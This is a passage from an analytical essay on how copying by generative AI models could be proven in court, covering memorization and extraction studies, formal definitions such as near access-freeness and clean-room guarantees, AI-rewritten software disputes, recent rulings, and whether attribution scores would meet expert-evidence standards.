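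Prompts can supply words less obviously. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of certain books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. The prompts contained detailed plot summaries of each excerpt, often with phrases from the book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* generated 100 responses per excerpt and counted any match of five or more words with any part of the book. In 24 of its 243 results, it reported coverage of 20 to 51 percent, though no response reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

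The paper did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, which would have served as a control. Another of its checks suggests that such books might also have scored well above zero. One model given extra training on synthetic stories instead of real books still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper described as near zero. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction. Cooper co-wrote most of the extraction studies described here and so is not a neutral critic, but the objection about controls is sound. Cooper published the critique because current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking about citing the paper in court.

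### Evidence with a stated error rate

Two related proposals would turn access and similarity into quantities that each side could test. *GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning* (Chien, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines both as games between a plaintiff and a defendant and uses the plaintiff's success rate as the evidence. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, from the same group, develops the idea and applies it to the model instead of its outputs.

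The access game is the coin flip described above. In the similarity game, the claimant uses the model to reconstruct her work from partial information about it, such as a caption or a description. She succeeds if the reconstruction falls within an agreed distance of the original. Her evidence is a statement of the form "this method comes within distance η with probability at least γ". The partial information has to be realistic, because a claimant who started with the full text could return it without using the model.

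A developer would want to prove the opposite, that no method can do well. Saha and colleagues show that differential privacy is enough for this. It is a way of training that limits how much adding or removing a few items can change the probability of any resulting model. The limit depends on two numbers, ε and δ, and it implies that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

If a model is trained with differential privacy, with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, no membership test with a 1 percent false-positive rate can have a true-positive rate above about 2.7 percent. The guarantee must cover every item that contains the song's expression, so if a chorus appears on 40 pages, it must hold when all 40 are removed at once. Training this way can also make a model noticeably worse.

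These definitions are useful mainly because a claimant can check a developer's guarantee. If she finds a method that beats the stated limit, the guarantee is false. But the definitions have the same practical problem as membership inference, because the false-positive rate still refers to a model trained without the work. The parties must also agree on a measure of distance, and no formula captures what copyright law means by similar expression.

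### When does a model contain a copy?

Extraction is evidence about the model as well as its outputs. If the model itself contains a copy of the song, then creating the model or downloading it to another computer makes a copy of the song, even if nobody asks for the lyric, though fair use might excuse this. US courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy. The Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cites no case for this. They predict that under current law, courts will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, but they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of the AI copyright cases they discuss.

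A functional test would exclude much of what a model has memorized in the scientific sense. A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be far higher than a model would assign to a passage it never saw, yet someone making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of producing the passage once. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book could be extracted word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. By Lemley and Cooper's prediction, the first Harry Potter book would probably count as a copy in that model, and most other books would not.

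Whether the model is a copy and where a disputed lyric came from are separate questions. If the lyric contains 50 or more consecutive tokens of the songwriter's song, those words were not in the prompt, and comparable unseen songs score far lower, then copying in fact is hard to deny and an influence score would add little.

### Lyrics that only resemble the song

Extraction tests check for a particular sequence of words. Researchers can relax them slightly. Accepting up to five changed tokens in a passage of 50, for example, raised the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. This catches a changed spelling or a dropped comma, but not a verse that retells the songwriter's story in new words, a lyric in her style, or one that combines her central image with somebody else's rhyme scheme. These have no agreed target sequence whose probability could be measured.

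A failed extraction test is no defence in such cases, because the claimant never alleged that the model could reproduce her song. A successful test doesn't help her either, because it doesn't show that the model drew on her song when it generated something different. Her only remaining evidence is whatever resemblance a listener can hear and proof that the developer trained on her work.

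## Can a model trained on a work create independently of it?

What counts as independent creation by a model determines how much the songwriter can prove from a resemblance and the fact that the model was trained on the song.

On one reading, training on a work counts as access to it, much as owning a record does. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call a work's presence in the training set powerful evidence of access. They expect that the crucial factual question will often be whether the work was in the training set. If it was, a similar output supports an inference of copying, and the lack of any intent to copy doesn't help the developer, just as it didn't help George Harrison.

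On the other reading, if a model trained without the song would have written much the same lyric, the lyric is independent in substance, even though the developer had a copy of the song. Computer scientists and economists have built formal definitions on this idea.

### A comparison with a model trained without the song

The best-known definition is near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed as a way to prevent infringing outputs. It compares the real model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the real model gives output y to prompt x, and safe(y | x) the same probability for the safe model. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, prompt and output,

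p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x).

The number k is measured in bits, so each extra bit doubles the allowed ratio. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all the outputs a court would find substantially similar to the song.

Suppose the safe model has a 10⁻¹² chance of producing something substantially similar to the song. If k is 10, then 2^k is 1,024, so the real model's chance is at most about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A model that has memorized the song can't meet that limit. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage, the model trained on the song was about 5 × 10²⁵ times as likely to produce the passage as a model not trained on the song, so k would have to be at least 85.

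Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computing. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For any given work, the model trained without it is the safe model. They then combine the two models by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each output and rescaling the results to add up to one.

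For example, suppose each half-model reproduces a different memorized song half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Each song has a probability of 0.5 in one model and zero in the other, so the combined model never produces either. Rescaling makes every other output twice as likely as it was in either half-model, so k equals 1.

The method fails if copies of the song end up in both halves. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping works by content or author before splitting the data. They also point out that a model trained only on material older than the song would be safe for it.

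If a user pastes the lyric into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will do so too, so the real model can repeat it without exceeding the limit. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, since nobody would blame a word processor for text that its user pasted into it.

### Copying from one source instead of another

Vyas and colleagues left open whether courts would accept their guarantee. Lee and colleagues object that, under copyright law, someone who copied from one author cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied from somewhere else.

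Lee and colleagues build their example on Judge Learned Hand's 1936 remark that someone who by some magic composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew, without knowing the original, would be its author. They call this second poet Shmeats. A person who copies Shmeats's ode infringes his copyright, even though Keats's identical poem is free to copy. Hand had used the same reasoning when he found that Jerome Kern had copied "Dardanella".

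The objection is correct, and the guarantee is also less useful in court than it first appears. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024) distinguishes predicting how often a model will infringe from judging one output. Near access-freeness helps with the prediction. But a court already has the output and can compare it with the song, and the output is no less similar to the song because such outputs are rare.

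Chiba-Okabe finds that the guarantee limits how far similarity can serve as evidence of access. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10 percent chance that the developer trained on the song, and k is 1. Even a perfect match can then raise that chance only to about 18 percent. The limit is irrelevant if the developer's records show that the song was in the training data. Chiba-Okabe also considers this use of the guarantee ethically debatable, because it makes a developer's training data harder to infer.

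A safe model trained without a particular song or anything derived from it could still provide useful evidence by showing how unusual the disputed lyric is, which Ronald Selle's expert never showed for Selle's tune. The lyric would be weak evidence of copying if the safe model produced it about as often as the real model did, but coincidence would be a poor explanation if the safe model almost never produced it.

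### How a near access-free model can still copy

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, agrees that the legal defence fails and proves that the mathematical protection can fail too. In one proof, the training method builds a hidden table linking a short description of each work to its full text. Given a description of a Dr. Seuss book, the half-model trained on the book gives it a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. The other half-model gives the book a tiny but nonzero probability. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each text leaves the book as the only possible output, and rescaling raises its probability to 1.

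The user in this example supplied only the book's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and got back all of its expression. The proof is consistent with the mathematics of Vyas and colleagues because k can vary with the prompt under the method of combining half-models, and k is enormous for this prompt.

A small, fixed k does not solve the problem either, because it limits each answer separately and a user can ask many questions. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits, so any particular answer has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The real model could always answer with ten bits of the song and still satisfy the limit for k = 10. A user could then recover a song of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, in 800 prompts.

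Both models are contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many ordinary settings. But Cohen also describes some experimental evidence against it, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model with this kind of protection. When the prompt was the original caption of a copyrighted picture, a single attempt infringed 0.40 percent of the time. Generating many pictures and keeping the closest one raised this to 13.64 percent. With specially written prompts, the same method raised the rate from 8.52 to 77.36 percent. The result isn't conclusive, because the protection they tested differed from the published version.

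### A clean room for users

Cohen's replacement draws on clean-room design, a software industry practice in which one team studies a program and describes in writing what it does. Another team, which has never read the program's code, writes a new program from the description. Any similarity between the two programs should then come from the description or from chance.

Cohen applies this to a person using a model. Suppose the developer had removed from the training data every item that stems from a particular work, including adaptations and parodies. A user is blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to that work with the resulting model is at most a small number, β, and if the same holds for every other copyrighted work, including those never in the training data. The training method is clean if every blameless user's chance of copying *any* copyrighted work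 with the real model is at most another small number, κ.

This definition covers everything the user does, including asking 800 questions in a row. It doesn't protect someone who pastes in the lyric and asks for a copy, because that person would have copied it in the clean room too.

Cohen proves that differential privacy, the training technique that limits the effect of any one item, provides this protection if the dataset is "golden". In a golden dataset, no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. It could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. Leaving out a term that is usually negligible, the guarantee is

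κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β,

where ε is the privacy limit and N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data draws on.

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, the risk of copying something is at most about 3 percent. At 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a number greater than 1, which guarantees nothing. (Cohen suggests that 10⁻⁶ would be enough for a user willing to accept a 10 percent risk, but the formula requires about 3 × 10⁻⁹.)

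The conditions are also hard to meet. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to pretrain a general model is "hopeless". A chorus that appears on 40 web pages would break the rule. No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen's main reason for thinking that people can be blameless is that they avoid copying every day, despite constant exposure to other people's work.

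As a practical alternative, Cohen proposes that the company providing the model pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the model's training data. Experts could determine this by examining the data, without reconstructing how the model produced the output.

### A work with many imitators

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output should count as infringing a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. They would add this test to existing law, which they think deals poorly with imitations of style. Under the test, a passage that copies no sentence of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* could still infringe it if no model could have written the passage without training on the novel.

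The rule can also permit close copies, for example when the copied work has many imitators. One of Liang and Lu's simplified models treats works as points and assumes that AI can generate anything between existing works. Suppose three songs lie at 0, 4 and 10 on a line. Under the rule, an AI song at 8 infringes the song at 10, because without that song the AI could generate only songs between 0 and 4.

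If an imitator releases a song at 9, the model could reach 8 without the original, so the AI song no longer infringes. If another imitator exaggerates the style and releases a song at 10.1, the model could generate the original without having trained on it, so even an exact reproduction would be permissible.

Liang and Lu prove that, in general, the set of permissible outputs grows whenever an infringing output is added to the training data as a work in its own right. They also prove that if new works rarely differ much from existing ones, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks to zero as the collection grows. That share may not shrink to zero in fields where breakthroughs keep occurring. This is a plausible description of how dependence on single works disappears, but as a rule of infringement it would leave the most imitated artists with the least protection, including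 against verbatim copying.

Liang and Lu let owners bring claims as a group. If the songs at 9, 10 and 10.1 are removed together, the AI song at 8 depends on them again. But the songwriter might have to bring her claim with the people who copied her. Cohen's clean room avoids this by removing everything that stems from her song, whoever owns it. Before the experiment, though, someone must make a legal judgment about which imitations took her expression and which took only her ideas.

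The same problem affects the legal conclusions people have drawn from attribution decay, the finding that removing any one item has less effect as training sets grow. Gifford told MIT that untraceable outputs would raise questions about fair use, whether the outputs could be copyrighted as new works, and how authors would be paid. Grimmelmann, a critic of near access-freeness, concluded only that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

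Grimmelmann's reading fits the law better. Independent creation requires that the work was not a source at all, but a removal test shows only whether the model could have produced the output without it.

### Software rewritten by AI

Programmers are already arguing about these questions, because AI can now rewrite a whole program in hours. In March 2026, Dan Blanchard released a new version of chardet, a Python library that guesses which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim had written the original in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that modified versions must also carry. Blanchard, who had maintained the library for more than a decade, had Anthropic's Claude write the new version and chose the MIT licence for it, which has very few conditions.

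Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, since the maintainers had ample exposure to the original code. Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation, but replied that clean-room methods are only a means of ensuring that the new code is not derived from the old. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes his evidence: JPlag, a plagiarism detector, found that the new version was at most 1.29 percent similar to the previous release, while other releases had typically been 80 to 93 percent similar. Blanchard had also started in an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

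The old code could still have reached the new version in three ways. Blanchard knew it well and designed the rewrite. Claude opened one file from the old project, a list of character sets and their properties, while it worked. Claude may also have learned the code in training, which starting in an empty folder would not undo. Willison thinks Claude was very likely trained on chardet, though he had no way to confirm it.

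A low similarity score also does not prove that the new code is independent. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would also score low, though most people would agree that it was derived from the original. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) makes the same point and adds that coding agents remove the separation between teams, because the same program can read the old code and write the new code.

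The JPlag score is more useful for judging whether any protected expression survived the rewrite. If none did, the new code doesn't infringe, wherever its ideas came from. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote a later version of the LGPL, commented that nobody he knew of had identified any such expression in the new chardet, and that he saw no basis for requiring the old licence. The lack of protected expression is Blanchard's best argument, and it doesn't depend on independent creation. JPlag alone can't prove that lack, though, because a detector that compares code piece by piece may miss copied structure.

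The dispute had not reached court by June 2026, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, found that no court had ruled on whether AI output counts as independent creation when the original code was part of the input. It describes a case where this question might have mattered. After Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of its Claude Code software, AI-assisted rewrites appeared online within 48 hours. Anthropic's takedown notices reached direct copies but not the rewrites.

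In October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas announced replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, under the name ArtCraft. He built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and called them clean-room versions. Guadamuz (2026), in *Recreating Adobe*, explains that "clean-room" here means building from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's programs behave. For example, the Photoshop replacement uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* predicts lawsuits and reports that ArtCraft has since added substitutes for office and design software.

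ArtCraft probably has a better claim to independence than chardet, because Adobe's code is proprietary, so a model is less likely to have trained on it. But Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the clean-room process would withstand scrutiny. When he asked Claude about its abilities, the reply included a warning that it can't always tell whether its code resembles code from its training. A model's account of itself is weak evidence either way, so a developer who instructs a model not to copy shouldn't rely on the model to report any copying.

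### Evidence that a model did not draw on the code

The strongest evidence of independent creation would be training records showing that neither the original code nor anything derived from it was in the data. Lee and colleagues compare this with the Bee Gees' tape. They explain that such evidence is hard to produce because a developer has to show that the data contains no copies, including altered versions that a search for exact matches would miss, while a claimant needs to find only one.

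If the model did train on the code, an expert can look for traces of it in the output. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tested whether coding agents could rebuild AI tools for biology, used two checks. Another AI model read the record of each attempt for signs that the agent had accurately recalled several non-obvious details of the original. The researchers also measured how much of the new code matched the original in runs of at least 25 tokens. They considered neither check conclusive, because an agent can use memorized code without repeating it word for word.

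*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes a more detailed audit, of chess programs written by AI. The audit checked which outside software each program relied on, whether its core used an existing chess library, whether it contained distinctive constants or interfaces from well-known chess programs, and whether the agent had described its work as "ported from" or "based on" something else. It found no recognizable copies.

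Distinctive constants are good evidence of copying when an expert finds them, as were the four invented subscribers in Rural's telephone directory. Their absence is weaker evidence that nothing was copied, because a rewrite can replace them. The audit also treated copying as impossible in languages where no comparable chess program existed, such as pure CSS, the language for styling web pages. The lack of a comparable program rules out line-by-line copying, but not the kind of translation Corbet described.

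Comparing models would be more informative. Liang and Lu suggest checking whether models trained without a work produce similar outputs. For chardet, an expert could give the same design document to Claude and to an equally capable model trained without the library, and have each write the program many times. The expert would count how often each model repeated choices from the old code that have no practical purpose, such as odd names, an arbitrary order of steps or mistakes. If Claude repeated them no more often than the other model, training on chardet would explain little of the resemblance.

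Nobody has reported such a test, and a suitable second model may not exist. Deciding what to leave out of its training data would also be difficult, because Pilgrim's chardet was itself a Python translation of a Mozilla library. A model trained without chardet but with Mozilla's code could repeat many of the same choices. That result would show that Claude could have learned them from Mozilla's code, but not that it actually did so.

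## Would attribution scores meet the standard for evidence in court?

Attribution scores would be a new kind of evidence in cases about AI and copying. So far, judges in these cases have mostly compared texts and looked at what a model produced when prompted.

### Comparing headnotes one at a time

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to train an AI search engine on Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused to license it to a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase, whose lawyers had used the headnotes to write legal questions.

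Thomson Reuters had to show that the questions came from its headnotes and not from the court opinions, which anyone may copy. Headnotes often follow an opinion closely, so a question could resemble a headnote because both came from the same opinion. Ronald Selle's claim against the Bee Gees failed partly because the two songs could also have had a common source.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas tested for copying by comparing each question with both the headnote and the opinion. If a question looked more like the headnote than the opinion, he treated that as strong circumstantial evidence of copying. The real texts are sealed, so he made up an example from *Feist*. In it, the question and the headnote both use the phrase "for copyright purposes", while the opinion has "as the term is used in copyright".

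Bibas went through 2,830 headnotes this way and found copying so obvious for 2,243 of them that no reasonable jury could disagree. Both sides agreed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw. Ross's expert had reported that the questions in this batch closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions, and Bibas treated this as a concession.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, which Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross did not contest the copying on appeal, which concerned whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use was fair. Ross's search engine only returned passages from judicial opinions and generated no text, so neither court had to decide whether an AI output derived from a headnote.

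An attribution expert could still learn from the three-way comparison. A high score for the songwriter's song means little until the expert has also scored the lyric's other possible sources.

### Lyrics in Munich and watermarks in London

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a suit that the German music rights society GEMA had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics reproduced by ChatGPT (Cousins, 2025, *Artificial intelligence*). OpenAI argued that its model held only statistical knowledge and that users were responsible for any infringement their prompts produced. The court found that the model had memorized the lyrics, which were too long and complex to recur by chance. German courts usually reason this way when two works match extensively.

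In its London lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any copying took place in the UK. The court rejected its remaining copyright claim but found limited trademark infringement, because some versions of the model generated pictures with Getty watermarks. Such a watermark is strong evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data, much as the invented subscribers in Rural's phone directory were evidence that Feist had copied it. But many photographs carry the same watermark, so it doesn't identify which one a generated picture came from.

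Daniela De Pasquale, a lawyer in Milan, told Cousins that "the smoking gun is always the output". She reasons that if a model produces the full lyrics of a song, the lyrics must have been in its training data. She adds that filters often stop a model from producing anything so recognizable. An attribution score would be most useful to a claimant who has no such output, but that claimant also has the fewest other ways to check whether the score is right.

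### What American courts ask of claims about outputs

The best-known American rulings of 2025 concerned fair use, not whether anyone had copied. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on books was fair use but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library was infringement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

Copyright claims about AI outputs have to pass the usual similarity test. *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test in weighing AI output* (Whitford, 2026) reported in May that judges were still requiring copyright owners to plausibly allege substantial similarity. Even a high attribution score can't help meet that requirement.

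Claimants can meet the requirement without a word-for-word match. According to the law firm ECJ Law, a federal court in New York let David Baldacci and other authors continue with a claim that ChatGPT's summaries and proposed sequels infringed their books. The court reasoned that even a condensed version can take protected characters, narrative structure and plot. In a case against the AI company Cohere, the same court accepted allegations that AI summaries closely followed the phrasing and structure of news articles, and it declined to set a minimum percentage of copied text. Barry Sookman (2025) reports a similar result in publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI. These rulings all decided whether a claim could go ahead, and at that stage a court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true.

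In Baldacci's case, the court also said it needed a factual inquiry to decide how and why a model had generated particular outputs. ECJ Law lists memorization, other effects of training, and reconstruction from the prompt as possible explanations. Attribution evidence would be relevant because it could help distinguish the first two from the third.

For now, claimants mainly present outputs as evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI*, a tracker of court cases, describes an exhibit in the *New York Times* lawsuit with 100 examples of GPT-4 output. The newspaper had prompted the model with a short snippet from the start of each article, and said the model then recited, closely summarized or imitated its journalism. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug.

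If OpenAI is right about the attempts, that matters much more for how often ordinary users would see such text than for whether the text came from the *Times*. In the earlier example, a model that never trained on a song would produce a 50-token passage from it about 7 times in 10²⁷ attempts. Even after 50,000 attempts, the chance of getting the passage by coincidence would be less than one in 10²¹.

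### The Copilot decision

The developers of Copilot, a tool that writes code, trained it on public projects on GitHub. Many of those projects have licences that allow copying only if the copy includes the author's name and the licence. Several programmers sued, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without their names or the licences.

The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that makes it unlawful to remove or alter copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim. Judge Eric Miller (2026) explained that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work.

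The court did not decide that Copilot creates code independently, though "new works" might suggest it. The programmers had no ordinary infringement claim left in the case, only this claim and two for breach of contract. The court also refused to consider an "input" theory of liability, because the programmers had forfeited it. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting the defendants, but its *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that AI-generated code can still infringe. It adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information.

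None of these rulings depended on an attribution score, so the best guide to how an American court would treat one is the law on expert evidence.

### Rule 702 and the rule that stalled

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify only if the side calling her shows that four things are more likely true than not:

- her specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury decide a disputed fact
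- she has enough facts or data
- her principles and methods are reliable
- she has applied them reliably to the case

The judiciary added the "more likely than not" standard to the text of the rule only in 2023. Judge Jesse Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that it did so because many courts had been letting doubtful experts testify and leaving juries to decide how much weight to give them.

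Courts judge a method's reliability by the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method can be and has been tested, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The factors are flexible, so a method can fail one and still be admissible.

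Rule 702 already applies to experts who use AI. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap only where someone other than an expert reports an AI's conclusions, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The songwriter might likewise try to testify that a website had traced 30 percent of a lyric to her song, without knowing how the website worked.

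A proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the evidence committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, over the Justice Department's dissent. The comments were mixed. Many commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always be required. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and printed a new draft for further study.

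Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

The delay makes little difference to a well-funded claimant, who would call an expert anyway. The new draft still indicates what worries judges. Furman's example of the evidence his committee had in mind is a program that compares two works of art. The note attached to the draft also warns about "function creep", or using a system for a purpose its makers did not intend. Attribution is open to that objection, since many researchers developed influence functions to debug models and find mislabelled data.

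### Does the score answer the legal question?

A judge has to ask whether a method would help decide the fact in dispute before asking whether it is accurate. The Supreme Court's example in *Daubert* was the phases of the moon, which can reliably show whether a certain night was dark but not whether somebody was likely to behave irrationally that night.

An influence score for a whole lyric has a similar problem, because it may reflect only what the model learned from the song about rhyme or country music. The score is relevant only if it concerns the disputed words and excludes the effect of general subject and style.

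If removing a song from the training data leaves the output unchanged, a developer might offer that result as proof of independent creation. Even if the test were accurate, the result would be irrelevant, because courts ask only whether the song was a source.

### Applying the *Daubert* factors

Researchers can test every attribution method by retraining, and they have often done so, though mainly on small models. Some older kinds of forensic evidence have been tested less. Influence functions have done well when researchers removed large subsets of the training data, but badly when they removed single examples. Unlearning has passed tests on sets of hundreds of pictures. An expert who applied either method to a large commercial model would be assuming that it works equally well at that size and for a single work.

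She could partly check this assumption on the disputed model itself. If the model can reproduce 200 long passages that each appear in only one training document, she could run her method on them and count how often it ranks the right document first. The test would be fairly convincing for verbatim copying, but less so for a lyric that only resembles the song, because nobody knows the right answer in that case.

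A court would want to know an attribution method's error rate, including how often it gives a high rank to a similar work that contributed nothing. Researchers usually report correlations, or how much worse a model becomes after they remove a whole set of examples, and neither figure shows how often that error occurs.

An expert can measure the random error in a removal test by training the model several times. A few runs would be enough to confirm that a memorized chorus disappears when every copy of the song is removed, but detecting the tiny effect of removing one page could take well over a thousand. Removal tests are therefore most precise for memorized songs, but a claimant can usually use extraction to prove that a song was memorized.

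An expert has to choose a damping constant, which layers of the model to include, how many unlearning steps to take and how many random seeds to use. No professional body has set standards for these choices, which can greatly affect the results. Two versions of mirrored unlearning shared only 6 percent of their top-ranked images.

The freedom to choose an attribution method is dangerous in a lawsuit because each side can try several methods privately. Under the federal rules on discovery, the other side normally can't question a consulting expert who will not testify. Suppose each method has a 5 percent chance of giving a high rank to a work the output was not derived from. If a claimant tries eight methods whose errors are independent, there is about a 34 percent chance that at least one will rank such a work highly. A judge could reduce the problem by requiring both experts to agree on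 the method and its settings before either sees a score.

Attribution does well on peer review. Statisticians have studied influence functions for decades, and Dai and Gifford published their removal experiments in *Nature Communications*. But peer reviewers were assessing scientific claims, such as that one method predicts the results of retraining better than another. The claim that a method can identify the source of one disputed output needs separate evidence.

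**Acceptance.** Most researchers accept retraining as the reference test for causal influence. Influence functions lack similar acceptance, and some researchers defend them only as estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. In cross-examination, a developer's lawyer would surely use the inventors' own caveats, such as the statement by Serrà and colleagues that mirrored unlearning does not establish a causal relation.

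A removal test on a comparable model probably has the best chance of being admitted, provided the expert is clear about what it measures. A court today would probably exclude an influence or unlearning score offered as proof that one song was the source of one lyric, mainly because nobody could give its error rate. If researchers measured that rate, the method could be useful even if it were often wrong.

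### How much a high rank would be worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a method gives a high rank to the true source of an output in 40 percent of cases. It also gives a high rank to a work that is merely similar in 5 percent of cases. A high rank is then 40 / 5 = 8 times as likely if the songwriter's song was the source as if it was only similar. This number is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the earlier odds by it gives the new odds:

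odds after the score = odds before the score × 8.

If the other evidence left the odds even, a high rank raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. If the other evidence was weak and left the odds at 1 to 20, a high rank raises them to 8 to 20, a probability of only 29 percent. A claimant with a high rank would therefore win the point only if the other evidence had already put the probability above about 11 percent.

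A low rank would be weak evidence for the developer. The method gives a low rank to 60 percent of true sources and 95 percent of merely similar works, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63. A 50 percent probability that the work was a source would fall to about 39 percent.

The ratio depends heavily on which works the expert uses to measure false alarms. If she used random songs, the method might rank only 0.1 percent of them highly, and the ratio would appear to be 400. Odds of 1 to 20 would then become 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent. But the developer will say that the model drew on other songs of the same kind, so the relevant false-alarm rate is the one for songs that resemble the lyric just as closely. Using random songs would also count the resemblance twice, since the jury has already heard evidence of it.

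Sampling adds more uncertainty. If the expert tested 100 similar songs and 5 got a high rank, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. The ratio could then be from about 3.5 to 24, even if the 40 percent figure were exact.

An expert might try to strengthen the evidence by using two methods. If both have a likelihood ratio of 8 and both rank the song highly, multiplying the ratios gives 64, which would raise odds of 1 to 20 to a probability of 76 percent. Multiplying is valid only if the two methods' errors are independent. The errors of influence functions and mirrored unlearning probably aren't, because the two methods are nearly the same calculation when the changes to the model are small.

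How the songwriter came to suspect that her song was the source also matters. If she heard the lyric and recognized it, the resemblance gives her some evidence before the test. But suppose a company runs the method on 1,000 similar songs, only one of which was the source, and contacts every songwriter whose song ranks highly. It should expect about 50 false matches and has only a 40 percent chance of finding the true source. Without other evidence, the probability that any particular match is right would be less than 1 percent.

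### Who has the model and the records?

The developer has almost everything an expert would need. The table shows what each kind of test requires besides the disputed output.

| Test | What the expert needs |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The claimant's work and a way to prompt the model |
| Exact-match search | The training data |
| Influence function | The weights, the works to score and a sample of the training data |
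| Mirrored unlearning | The same, plus a copy of the model that she may alter |
| Exact influence (MAGIC) | The training data and code, the random seed and the order of the data |
| Retraining | The training data and code, and enough computing to train the model again |

In an American lawsuit, a claimant can use discovery to ask for documents and data that the developer possesses or controls. The request must be relevant and proportionate, and the court judges proportionality by considering factors such as the cost, the amount at stake and which side has the information. Weights and training data are trade secrets, so a judge would probably let the claimant's experts examine them only under a protective order, perhaps on the developer's computers.

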